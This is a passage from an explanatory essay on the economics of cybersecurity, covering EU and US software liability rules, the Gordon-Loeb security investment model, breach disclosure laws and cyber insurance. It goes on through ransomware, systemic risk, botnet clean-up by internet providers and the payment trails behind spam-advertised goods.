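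Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that reporting may increase the pressure on companies to fix flaws. That is plausible, but the 14-day period begins only once a fix exists, so the reporting deadlines alone do not force a manufacturer to produce one. The duty also depends on what the manufacturer knows. It covers products the manufacturer no longer supports, but Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that companies do not have to search those products for problems, so a company could avoid some reports by not looking.

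Some manufacturers may not know about the rules. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, cites an industry survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act.

From December 2027 manufacturers will have to build security into their products and deal with flaws during a support period. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* adds that some products may need an outside assessment before sale. If the manufacturer chooses and pays the assessor, as is normal under EU product rules, this could recreate the problem with the Common Criteria. Much will depend on whether the national authorities that enforce the Act penalise lenient assessors.

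### The American proposal

In March 2023 the Biden administration proposed making vendors liable for insecure software as part of its National Cybersecurity Strategy. It wanted Congress to stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, and to shield companies from liability if they followed good development practices. Congress had passed no such law when the administration ended in January 2025.

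Federal agencies had used their power as customers to ask vendors to state that they developed software securely. In June 2025 President Trump cancelled a plan for the government to verify more of these statements. In January 2026 his budget office withdrew the general requirement for them and left each agency to decide what to demand. An agency has a reason to choose carefully, since it suffers if the software fails. But its purchasing rules protect other customers only when those customers buy the same product, and the rules don't compensate anyone.

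Many large vendors sell the same software in Europe and America, so the European rules may make American users safer too. If so, comparing security in the two places would understate the rules' effect.

### Objections to making vendors liable

Liability could ruin volunteers who write open-source software, which anyone may use and modify for free. The directive exempts such software when people develop or supply it outside a business. A company that builds it into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects, so it has reason to check the code or pay someone to maintain it. Small software firms get less protection. A manufacturer that uses a small firm's component can agree not to recover compensation from that firm, but an injured customer can still sue the firm directly.

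It may also be hard to prove what caused a loss. Someone whose files disappear may have had an insecure router, an infected laptop and a password that she used on several websites. If she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, so the Cyber Resilience Act should make some claims easier from December 2027. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her loss, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

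This should help a victim who knows which product to blame. But if the router, the laptop and the password are equally plausible causes, she will struggle to show that any one of them is the likely cause. Few people will sue over a 40-euro data recovery bill. The directive lets somebody bring a claim on behalf of many victims, but if most small losses never reach a court, manufacturers will continue to ignore them.

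Critics also worry that liability would slow innovation, since a vendor that pays for flaws will test its products for longer. Some delay is desirable, as in the accounting example, where waiting six months prevented 10 million euros of losses. Making vendors pay for flaws they could not have found would be more worrying. Under the directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence for some products. The EU expects clearer liability rules to encourage people to adopt new technology, but the directive's recitals cite no measurements to support this.

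Anderson and Moore doubted that Microsoft could buy insurance if the law made vendors bear software risks. Insurers can cover house fires because few houses burn down at once, while one flaw in a popular program can harm millions of customers in the same week. The directive limits this danger by excluding claims by businesses and claims for pure economic loss, but these exclusions also remove much of the incentive liability could have given vendors to make software secure. The European Commission must evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030 and assess whether companies can get insurance against such claims.

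## Company data breaches: investment, disclosure and insurance

Much of the harm from insecure software occurs at companies that hold other people's data. These companies decide how much to spend on security, but they don't bear the whole loss when they spend too little. A retailer that loses its customers' card details pays investigators and lawyers, while the customers spend their own time and money dealing with the fraud.

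### How much a firm should spend

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a model of this decision, whose cost function researchers have since reused for AI developers' safety spending. Suppose a firm that spends nothing has a probability *v* of suffering a breach this year, and a breach would cost it *L*. If it spends *z* on security, the probability falls to *v*/(1 + *az*), where *a* measures how effective the spending is. The firm wants to minimise its spending plus its expected loss:

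cost = *z* + *vL*/(1 + *az*)

Another euro is worth spending as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than a euro. The next euro reduces it by *avL*/(1 + *az*)², so the firm should stop when this equals 1. Solving for *z* gives the best level of spending:

*z* = (√(*avL*) − 1)/*a*

If *avL* is less than 1, even the first euro saves less than it costs, and the firm should spend nothing.

Let *v* be 0.5, *L* be €2 million and *a* be 0.00001. The first €100,000 of security spending then cuts the probability of a breach from 50% to 25%, while the next €100,000 only cuts it to about 17%. Since *avL* is 10, the formula puts the company's best spending at about €216,000. Suppose a breach would also cost customers and other outsiders €6 million. The best spending for society depends on the whole €8 million loss, so *avL* rises to 40 and the best spending to about €532,000.

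| Spending | Chance of a breach | Firm's expected loss | Outsiders' expected loss | Total cost, including spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | €1,000,000 | €3,000,000 | €4,000,000 |
| €216,000 (best for the firm) | 15.8% | €316,000 | €949,000 | €1,481,000 |
| €532,000 (best for society) | 7.9% | €158,000 | €474,000 | €1,165,000 |

The firm underinvests by €316,000. Spending that much more would save outsiders €474,000, but the firm would get back only half of its money.

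As with software, customers can't see how much care a firm takes over security. In the model in *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a paper published by the Bank of Canada, firms underinvest as a result. A regulator in the model can correct this equally well by setting a minimum level of security or by moving the cost of attacks from clients to firms.

### The 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb are best known for showing that, in the two families of formulas they studied, a firm should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of its expected loss *vL* on security. Those families include the formula above, and the limit in the example is €368,000.

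The number comes from a case in which each euro removes the same fraction *k* of the remaining risk, so the probability of a breach is *ve*^(−*kz*) and the best spending is ln(*kvL*)/*k*. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *kvL*, and it reaches its maximum of 1/*e* when *x* = *e*. In the earlier formula, each euro removes a smaller fraction of the remaining risk than the one before, and the best spending never exceeds 25% of the expected loss.

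The limit holds as long as no euro removes a larger fraction of the remaining risk than the euro before it. Some security spending doesn't meet this condition. Suppose replacing a firm's old systems costs €900,000, and each euro removes the same amount of risk until none is left. A firm with an expected loss of €1 million should then spend the full €900,000, or 90% of that loss. In 2006, Jan Willemson published one counterexample that required spending half the expected loss and others, under slightly looser assumptions, that required nearly all of it.

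Even where the limit holds, it applies only to the losses that the firm counts. The best investment for society, €532,000, is 53% of the firm's own expected loss, so a firm that treats 37% as a rule would spend too little from society's point of view. The 37% figure is also a maximum rather than a target, and nobody can read *a* from a firm's accounts. The model also assumes that attackers don't respond, for example by moving on to a weaker firm.

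### What breaches cost other people

Outsiders' losses are hard to measure because victims of identity theft rarely know which company leaked their details. Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026), in *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*, first estimated the average victim's loss using US surveys from 2008 to 2021 that included 41,091 victims. They counted lost time and the medical costs of distress as well as money. net.wars' *The Sutton effect* (2026) likens these losses to "shadow work", the tasks that companies push onto their customers.

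The researchers then tested whether identity theft rose in the one or two months after very large breaches, and used the increase to estimate how many victims each breach had. Their lower estimate covers short-term harm, and the upper estimate adds long-term harm that fades over time.

Even the lower estimates were 5 times what Heartland Payment Systems paid in settlements for its 2009 breach and 18 times what Target paid for its 2013 breach. For the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit bureau, the estimates ranged from $264 million to $1.72 billion, compared with a settlement of up to $700 million.

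These ratios are rough. Companies also pay for lawyers, investigations and lost business, so Target bore more of the total than the factor of 18 suggests. The surveys were many months apart, and Alkarmi and colleagues filled the gaps by assuming smooth change, which would hide any sudden rise after a breach that fell within a gap. They also had to estimate the number of stolen records for about a third of the breaches in their data.

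The average cost per victim has fallen since 2016, which the researchers think is probably due to chip cards and better fraud detection. They also suggest that one more stolen record does less harm when criminals already have so many. If so, settlements may have come closer to covering the harm partly because each stolen record does less harm, and companies may be no more accountable than before.

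### Whether attacked firms spend more

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analyzed survey data from Israeli firms using a statistical method that accounts for firms buying security after an attack. They found that security products adopted beforehand reduced breaches.

In *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) studied what firms do after a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. They matched each of 102 US organisations that had disclosed such attacks in 2019 or 2020 to a firm of similar size in the same industry that had not reported one. The table shows the average number of security functions (such as protecting systems or recovering from an attack), core product types and individual products in use.

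| | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Others, 2018 | Others, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security functions, out of 5 | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 |
| Core product types, out of 4 | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| All security products | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 |

The two groups started out nearly equal, and the attacked firms then broadened their protection more. The difference in the total number of products was not statistically significant. The data cover which products a firm has, not whether anyone configured them properly.

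An attack probably persuades managers that *v* is higher than they had thought, and they then spend more. But it doesn't change who pays for the next attack, so they still have no reason to count the outsiders' €6 million.

*How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) compares the accounts of large US public companies after 338 cyber incidents with those of similar companies that had no incident. Three financial quarters after a data breach, a company's liabilities were about 13% higher than they would otherwise have been, and it had invested more in property and equipment. After ransomware attacks, earnings fell without a comparable rise in investment.

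The two studies can both be right, since a few extra security products would hardly show in a large company's accounts. The accounting result is still hard to reconcile with a simple explanation based on incentives, because a ransomware victim bears much of the loss itself and so has a strong reason to invest. But accounts don't separate security from other spending, and some of the new liabilities after a breach could be legal claims.

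### Making companies tell their customers

A company that keeps a breach secret avoids some of its cost, because customers can't leave or sue over a breach they don't know about. California's law requiring companies to notify the people affected took effect in 2003, and by the end of 2009, 45 states had similar laws. Notified customers can protect themselves, for example by closing an account or blocking new credit in their name. The company has to pay for letters and helplines and may lose business. If these costs raised the loss from a breach in the earlier example from €2 million to €3 million, the company would spend about €287,000 on security instead of €216,000, and the chance of a breach would fall from 16% to 13%.

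Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, tested the laws by comparing states that adopted them at different times. Since such laws also raise the number of recorded breaches, they used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. They fitted this equation to half-yearly figures for all 50 states:

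log(thefts) = *β* × law + state effect + period effect + other factors + error

Here "law" equals 1 once a state's law is in force and 0 before. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the period effect removes changes that all states shared. The other factors include income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. The coefficient *β* therefore measures how thefts changed in states with a new law compared with other states.

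Identity thefts fell by 5.7% on average after states adopted data breach disclosure laws (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%). The journal version by Romanosky and colleagues gives 6.1%. Earlier drafts found weaker effects. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports an estimate of 2% from data up to 2007, and HP Labs Blog's *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not So Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008) quotes a draft that found no statistically significant effect.

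The researchers describe the 5.7% as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but the complaints cover all identity theft. If breaches caused 30% of all thefts and the laws affected only those, a 5.7% fall in the total would mean that thefts caused by breaches fell by about 19%.

Other limits of the data probably make the laws look weaker than they were. People who receive a letter about a breach may be more likely to report identity theft. A national company that improves its security because of one state's law also protects customers in states without one. But something else may have changed in the adopting states at the same time. States with more identity theft did not adopt the laws sooner, which removes one likely source of error but not all.

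The study doesn't show whether companies or customers caused the fall in thefts. A year after a law was adopted, thefts were about 3% lower, but from 18 months on the effect was no longer statistically significant. Stricter laws reduced thefts no more than weaker ones. Better security at companies should have had a more lasting effect, so perhaps customers were careful for a few months and then stopped reading the letters. Many never acted. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring.

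Companies may have had little to fear from data breaches. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach of more than 47 million customer records, or less than $4 a record. A year later, its quarterly profit was up by 47%.

Kesari later argued, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, that data breach notification laws differ too much to treat as one policy, since some require reports to regulators and others let companies judge whether a breach is likely to cause harm. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the laws' effectiveness "far from settled".

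### Insurers as enforcers of security

Insurance could encourage security without a regulator. An insurer sees claims from many firms, so it can learn which precautions work, charge careful firms less and refuse to cover careless ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) thought insurers had considerable potential to reduce companies' risks and prevent wider incidents.

In the Gordon–Loeb example, if an insurer covers the firm's whole loss for a fixed premium, the firm gains nothing from security and should spend nothing on it. This is moral hazard. If the premium instead equals the expected loss at the firm's actual level of security, the firm's total cost is again *z* + *vL*/(1 + *az*), and it chooses to spend €216,000. The insurer therefore has to observe the firm's security just to preserve the incentive the firm had without insurance. It could improve on that result if it knew more than the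 firm about which products work. But it has no reason to push spending up to €532,000 unless the law makes the firm, and so the insurer, pay for the outsiders' losses.

In practice, cyber insurers have struggled to set conditions. *Insurance as Crime Governance*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, compared them with kidnap insurers, which take control of negotiations, reward good practice and avoid competing on terms that would destabilise the market. Cyber insurers had trouble agreeing even on minimum standards, so customers decided for themselves how to handle security. An insurer that asks for more can lose business to one that asks for less, much as vendors could take their products to the least demanding evaluator. RUSI expected customers to become more careful when cover was scarce and expensive, since an insurer can demand more from a firm that cannot buy cover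 elsewhere.

Poor data makes it harder for insurers to know what to demand. Many companies acknowledge an attack without saying what it cost. The number of claims can also change quickly, and in the United States it rose from 5,955 in 2016 to 9,017 in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment. An insurer that relies on old claims may be measuring attacks that criminals no longer use.

### Insurance and ransom payments

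Critics accuse insurers of making ransomware worse. *The Case for Banning (and Mandating) Ransomware Insurance* sets out their argument but finds it too simple, partly because insurers also provide services before and after an attack. A policy may cover both the ransom and the cost of restoring systems, and the ransom is often much cheaper. In the critics' account, victims therefore pay more readily, criminals attack more often, and more firms buy insurance. Each payment also imposes an externality, because it funds attacks on others.

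*Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand* (Perdikakis, 2026) models the bargaining between a firm and its attacker. Insurance reduces the firm's losses if it refuses to pay, which should lower the ransom, but it also gives the firm more money to pay with. If attackers can see the contract, the first effect is stronger and demands fall. If they can't, and the firm would otherwise be short of cash, insurance can raise payments so much that the firm would be better off without it.

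In a ransom note quoted by TechTarget, the attackers behind Hardbit ransomware asked victims to reveal how much insurance they had and promised to demand no more than that. They presumably asked because they didn't know, so the worse case in Perdikakis's model, where attackers lack this information, may be common. But an intruder could also find the policy among the stolen files.

Researchers have looked for evidence that insured ransomware victims pay more often than uninsured ones, as theory suggests they might, and have found none. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, which draws on interviews with 65 professionals, identifies ways insurance can encourage or discourage payment. These effects could cancel out on average but still differ a lot between firms. Insured victims could also pay larger ransoms, even if they pay no more often.

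### When many firms fail at once

Insurers also worry that many clients will suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing €1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 10 claims and will very rarely see more than 20, so €20 million is nearly always enough. If instead all 1,000 firms use the same product, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it will cost every firm €1 million that year, the expected loss is still €10 million, but the insurer would owe €1 billion in one year out of a hundred.

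In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through companies around the world. *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk* lists losses of $870 million at the drug company Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk, and gives a White House estimate of $10 billion in total.

In *Systemic Cyber Risk*, Forscey, Bateman and colleagues (2022) describe systemic cyber risk as the possibility that a single failure spreads with catastrophic consequences. In a paper with the same title, Athey, Gandal and Moore (2025) ask why firms and governments do so little about a danger that few people deny. Athey, a Stanford economist, presented the argument in June 2026 in the opening lecture of the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS, *Program*, 2026). She and her colleagues expect advances in AI to make attackers more capable. They want governments to change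 firms' incentives, regulate carefully, provide digital public goods that any firm could use for free, and make it easier for new security companies to enter the market.

Their explanation depends partly on market structure. By their definition, as Hajizada and colleagues report it, a product creates systemic risk when a few suppliers dominate the market and their products have serious vulnerabilities. Choosing the most popular product may be sensible for a firm, but it adds to the number of firms that one flaw could disable, and the firm bears almost none of that extra risk.

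Hajizada and colleagues found that attacked firms moved further towards the largest vendors than other firms did, which seems to add to the problem. The researchers were reassured that no vendor ranked among the top five in more than one of the four core product types, but their own list has IBM in two. If a large vendor's products are more secure, a firm may be right to prefer it, and breaking up the market could lead to more but smaller breaches.

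A report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also titled *Systemic Cyber Risk*, built an index of the American financial system's vulnerability and attributed that vulnerability to a few of the largest firms. Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Apple were among the main contributors from the technology industry. If this is right, regulators could concentrate on these companies instead of supervising every bank that uses their products.

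An abstract for a seminar on Athey's paper, *Systemic Cyber Risk*, names the insurance industry as one possible remedy. Geer, Jardine and Leverett, in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, argue that insurers should consider market concentration when setting premiums. A firm would then pay more for insurance if it used the same product as everybody else, and so would bear some of the risk it adds. But an insurer that charged extra would lose customers to rivals that didn't, unless reinsurers or regulators made all insurers charge it.

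## Infected home computers and internet service providers

The owner of an infected home computer may lose almost nothing when that computer attacks somebody else, whereas a company that leaks its customers' data usually suffers some loss. In early 2000, attackers used hijacked machines to flood several well-known websites with more traffic than they could handle. According to Anderson, Hal Varian observed that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but would hardly spend $1 to stop their computers attacking Amazon or Microsoft. The sums are illustrative, and Anderson and Moore later retold the story with $20 instead of $100.

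A *botnet* is a network of hijacked computers that a criminal controls remotely. The criminal can use them to send spam, host fake bank pages, click on advertisements for money or flood a website with traffic. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) cites estimates from the late 2000s that around 5% of machines connected to the internet were infected.

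A botnet operator takes over whatever computers are easy to infect, anywhere in the world, and chooses targets for other reasons, so the victims are usually strangers to the computers' owners. Some malware also steals the owner's passwords, which would give her a reason to remove it. But an infected computer often seems to work normally, so she may not know it is infected.

### Who does the work when protection is shared

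Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city wall to illustrate three ways people's efforts can combine. Safety depends on *total effort* if the wall's strength is the sum of everyone's work. It depends on the *weakest link*, the person who built least, if attackers climb over at the lowest point. It depends on the *best shot*, the strongest single effort, if there are several walls and only the highest matters.

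In each case, a person chooses how much effort *x* to make so as to maximise

payoff = *vP* − *cx*

where *v* is what safety is worth to her, *c* is the cost of each unit of effort, and *P* is the probability that the defence holds. *P* depends on the total, the lowest or the highest effort.

Suppose two small internet providers, Northnet and Southnet, share a cable to the rest of the internet, and infected machines on either network can overload it. Either provider can hire a technician for €100 a day to clean up machines on both networks. After *X* days of work in total, the chance that the cable stays up all month is *X*/(1 + *X*). A working cable is worth €900 to Northnet and €1,600 to Southnet.

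| Days of work in total | Chance the cable stays up | Expected value to Northnet | Expected value to Southnet | Combined value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| 1 | 50% | €450 | €800 | €1,150 |
| 2 | 67% | €600 | €1,067 | €1,467 |
| 3 | 75% | €675 | €1,200 | €1,575 |
| 4 | 80% | €720 | €1,280 | €1,600 |

Southnet will pay for a third day, which is worth €133 to it, but not for a fourth, which is worth only €80. Northnet would stop at two days even if it were alone, because a third is worth only €75 to it. So Southnet buys three days and Northnet buys none. Northnet gets €675 without paying anything, while Southnet has €900 left after paying the technician. A fourth day would be worth €125 to the two of them together, but neither will pay for it.

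Each provider wants the work to continue until *v*/(1 + *X*)² equals *c*, or *X* = √(*v*/*c*) − 1. The provider with the higher ratio of *v* to *c* therefore does all the work, even if the other could do it more cheaply. If Northnet's technician charged only €80 a day, Northnet would still want only two days of work in total, so it would leave the work to Southnet.

Free riding does more damage in larger groups. If 25 providers like Southnet shared the cable, 19 days of work would be best for the group and would keep the cable up with 95% probability. They would still buy only three days in total, because each would consider only its own €1,600.

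The order in which they decide also matters. If Southnet could first commit to doing nothing, Northnet would buy two days, and Southnet would get €1,067 without paying anything. The cable would then be less reliable than if they decided at the same time.

In the weakest-link case, each provider would have to clean its own network, and the cable would be only as safe as the less secure network. Neither could free-ride, since doing less would reduce its own protection. But Southnet would gain nothing by doing more than Northnet, so each would spend at most two days on cleaning, and both might do none if each expected the other to do none. In the best-shot case, one provider would again do all the work.

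A flood from a botnet resembles the total-effort case, because each cleaned machine makes the flood a little smaller. But home users have much less to gain than Southnet. By the formula, anyone whose *v* is below *c* does nothing, and most people's *v* for protecting Amazon's website is close to zero. Amazon has plenty to gain, but it can't clean other people's computers.

Varian shows that the right fine can correct incentives in the total-effort case. If Southnet had to pay a fine of €900, equal to Northnet's loss, whenever the cable failed, it would count the full €2,500 loss and buy the fourth day. The fine should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Anderson reports that, for attacks that flood a target with traffic, Varian wanted the operators of the networks where the traffic originates to bear the cost. These operators could press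 their users to install protective software or include it in the subscription.

### Why providers can act, and why they may not

Internet service providers, domain registrars and payment processors are *intermediaries*, firms that attackers or victims depend on. A researcher who spots an infected machine usually sees only a numerical address, but the internet service provider knows which customer was using it. The provider can contact the customer or cut off her connection until she deals with the problem.

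Disconnecting infected customers costs a provider money, because they call the help desk and some may move to a rival. Few customers choose a provider for how well it protects other internet users. Providers do have some incentive to act, since other networks may refuse email from a provider whose customers send a lot of spam, and its customers then complain.

Van Eeten and Bauer had earlier found a provider with over four million customers that contacted about 1,000 of them a month. If only 1% of its customers had an infected machine, that would still be over 40,000 machines. But providers are not the source of the infections, and van Eeten and colleagues point out that being able to clean them up doesn't mean providers should have to. That depends on whether the benefit to everyone exceeds the cost.

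### A few dozen providers

To find out where the infected machines were, van Eeten and colleagues used a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had published or used. Between 2005 and 2008 it received connections from about 138 million different IP addresses. Botnets sent an estimated 80% to 90% of spam at the time, so most of these IP addresses probably belonged to infected machines. The researchers matched the addresses to 200 providers in 40 countries.

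Ten providers accounted for around 30% of the addresses worldwide, and 50 accounted for over half. The next 150 added only 8 percentage points. A government that wants providers to act can therefore achieve a lot by dealing with a few dozen large companies, even though there are thousands of providers.

Large providers have more infections mainly because they have more customers. Van Eeten and colleagues found that they had slightly fewer infected addresses per customer on average. This contradicts some researchers' earlier argument that the largest providers were the most careless because nobody could realistically block their email.

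Providers of similar size often differed a hundredfold in their number of infected addresses, and the gap could exceed tenfold even within one country. The differences also lasted. The same 34 providers were among the 50 with the most infected addresses in all four years. A simple explanation based on incentives does not easily account for this, because providers in the same country face much the same laws and competition. Revenue per customer made no difference. Managers apparently had considerable freedom to decide how much to do about infected computers.

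Some of the gap may come from how infections were measured. One computer can appear under several addresses, and several computers can share one address. The researchers checked their results against daily counts and the volume of spam and found similar patterns. But some providers block the channel computers use to send email directly, which can hide infections from the trap. The number of infected machines may therefore not differ a hundredfold, even though the number of addresses does.

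### Cutting off infected customers

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested quarantine on a European provider's customers whose devices were infected with Mirai, the malware behind the webcam attacks of 2016. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned infected customers to three groups. The provider put one group in quarantine, where customers could reach only 41 approved websites and saw a page explaining how to remove the infection. It emailed another group the same advice and told the control group nothing for 14 days.

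Customers could leave quarantine by filling in a form saying what they had done, but lost this option if the provider quarantined them repeatedly. Anyone who did nothing got their connection back after 30 days.

The researchers looked for signs of each infection in three sources of attack data. If they found any in the three weeks after the 14-day test, they counted the customer as still infected. The three-week window matters because they couldn't observe an infection while the customer was in quarantine.

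| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No message | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine worked better than doing nothing, and the difference was statistically significant. After two weeks, about 3 quarantined customers were still infected, compared with about 11 in the control group. The groups were small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Email had no visible effect.

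The result fits the incentive explanation, because quarantine makes customers suffer from their own infections. But quarantine is also harder to overlook than an email. Only half of the emailed customers the researchers interviewed remembered receiving the message, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing the connection from the effect of noticing the warning.

Surprisingly, 74% of the control group got rid of Mirai without being warned. Part of the explanation is that Mirai disappears when somebody restarts the device. Yet when Çetin and colleagues restarted vulnerable devices in their laboratory, most were reinfected within an hour. Among 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the experiment, only 5% showed signs of infection again in the following five months, and the researchers could not explain why so few did.

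Many customers misunderstood the problem. About a third of those in quarantine said they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which has no effect on an infected camera. But around 40% said they had disconnected a device, which works even if the owner does not understand why.

The experiment also shows that quarantine is costly for the provider. Just over half of the quarantined customers contacted the help desk, compared with 7.5% of those who got an email. That is about three callers for each additional customer who was clean after two weeks. Of all 137 customers quarantined before and during the experiment, 14 complained about losing service and 6 threatened to cancel their contracts. Some ran small businesses from home and couldn't work. Seventeen of the 76 customers interviewed were pleased with how the provider had handled things, but the provider pays for the calls while others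 get much of the benefit. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make providers partly liable before many of them adopt quarantine.

### National campaigns against Conficker

Several governments, including those of Germany, Japan and Australia, tried a gentler approach. Their national programmes collected and passed on reports of infected machines to providers, and helped customers clean up. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) tested whether these programmes sped up the removal of Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008.

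Infected computers looked for instructions at 250 new internet domains every day. The attackers needed to register only one of them, so a group of companies and researchers had to block all 250. This was a weakest-link problem, so two small mistakes in March 2009 let the attackers update part of the botnet. The defenders otherwise kept control of the domains, and the attackers eventually gave up. Nearly a million computers were still infected six years later.

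Because the infected computers kept contacting domains that the defenders now ran, Asghari and colleagues could track them in 62 countries until 2014. In the median country, the number of infected computers fell by 37% a year. Countries with national programmes did not do significantly better than the others (p = 0.54). A difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about half the time even if the programmes did nothing. With so few programmes to study, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

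Unlicensed software use and the general level of computer development explained 78% of the variation between countries in peak infection levels. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear losing access, which leaves known flaws unpatched. This suggests automatic updates may help more than any message to the owner.

The Conficker result is compatible with the quarantine experiment. Like the emails, the programmes informed providers and customers but mostly did not change who bore the cost of an infection. Providers may also have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. That was probably a mistake, since about 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a botnet that was still a serious threat, also appeared in the Conficker data. Germany did much of its work on Conficker before its national centre opened, so the comparison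 may miss some successful efforts. Finland, where the telecoms regulator and providers had worked together on clean-up since 2005, had low infection rates for years.

### Routers and television boxes

Attackers have since built much larger botnets from home routers and cheap TV streaming boxes. In July 2025 Google sued the unnamed operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of millions of Android devices, some of which came with malware already installed. Later that year a botnet called Aisuru, made up largely of routers and cameras, launched record-breaking floods of traffic, and by early 2026 a related botnet called Kimwolf had spread through streaming boxes.

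Lumen, which carries traffic between other companies' networks, responded by blocking traffic to many of the servers that controlled Aisuru and Kimwolf. Blocking requires nothing from the owners of infected devices, so it avoids the help-desk calls. But the devices stay infected, and the attackers can set up new servers.

Quarantine may work less well for these devices than it did for those infected with Mirai. Çetin and colleagues expected clean-up rates to fall once malware could survive a restart. If the malware came with the television box, restarting the box or changing its password won't remove it, and the owner may have to throw the box away.

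Providers may now have more reason of their own to act. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in October 2025 that the Aisuru botnet drew much of its power from devices on the networks of AT&T, Comcast, Verizon and other American providers, and that the outgoing attack traffic was disrupting service for other customers. Those providers therefore bear part of the loss that Varian wanted to put on them, without any change in the law. But their cheapest response may be to limit outgoing traffic during an attack. That would reduce the floods, but criminals could still use the infected devices for things that don't slow the network down, such as hiding the source of their own traffic.

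## Spam-advertised goods: banks and domain registrars as points of control

Infected home computers are hard to clean up, partly because internet providers have little reason to pay for the work. But much of the spam those computers send advertises something for sale, and the seller needs ordinary business services, such as a domain name and a bank to take customers' payments. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) investigated which of these services would be hardest for a seller to replace.

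One of the trails they followed began on 27 October 2010, when a botnet called Grum delivered an email advertising Viagra.

1. The link in the email used a domain name that somebody had registered nine days earlier with a Russian registrar, a company that sells domain names.
2. A machine in China supplied the numerical address for that name, which belonged to a web server in Brazil.
3. The server displayed a shop called Pharmacy Express.
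4. At the checkout, the shop sent the buyer to a payment page on another domain, hosted in Turkey.
5. The bank that had issued the buyer's card paid the shop's bank, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan.
6. Ten days later the order arrived in a padded envelope from a supplier in Chennai, India.

Pharmacy Express belonged to a Russian *affiliate programme*, a business that designs the shops, takes the payments and arranges delivery. Independent advertisers, many of them spammers, bring in the customers, typically for 30% to 50% of each sale. Only the programme needs a bank that accepts cards, and if it can't take payments, all of its advertisers lose their commissions.

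### What spam earns

Some of the same researchers had measured in 2008 how often spam leads to a sale. They ran machines that relayed instructions from the operators of the Storm botnet to its infected computers, and changed the links in some of the emails. People who clicked arrived at a harmless copy of an online pharmacy, which recorded how many tried to buy something.

| Stage | Number over 26 days |
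|---|---|
| Emails that Storm tried to send | 347.6 million |
| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 |

The spam led to 28 attempted purchases, one for every 12 million emails, which would have brought in $2,732. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the botnet. Scaling up from that share, they estimated that the whole campaign earned around $7,000 a day, though 28 buyers is a small sample for any estimate.

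At the reported market price of just under $80 per million emails, sending the messages would have cost over $25,000, about ten times what the orders were worth. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators were advertising for themselves and so avoided paying that price. If margins were as thin as this suggests, a defence could make spam unprofitable by making selling somewhat more expensive, without stopping every sale.

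### Three banks

For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010. They picked out the sites that sold medicines and herbal remedies, replica luxury goods or counterfeit software, and worked out which affiliate programme ran each one. They then attempted 120 purchases, using a new prepaid Visa card each time. The card issuer told them which bank had requested each payment.

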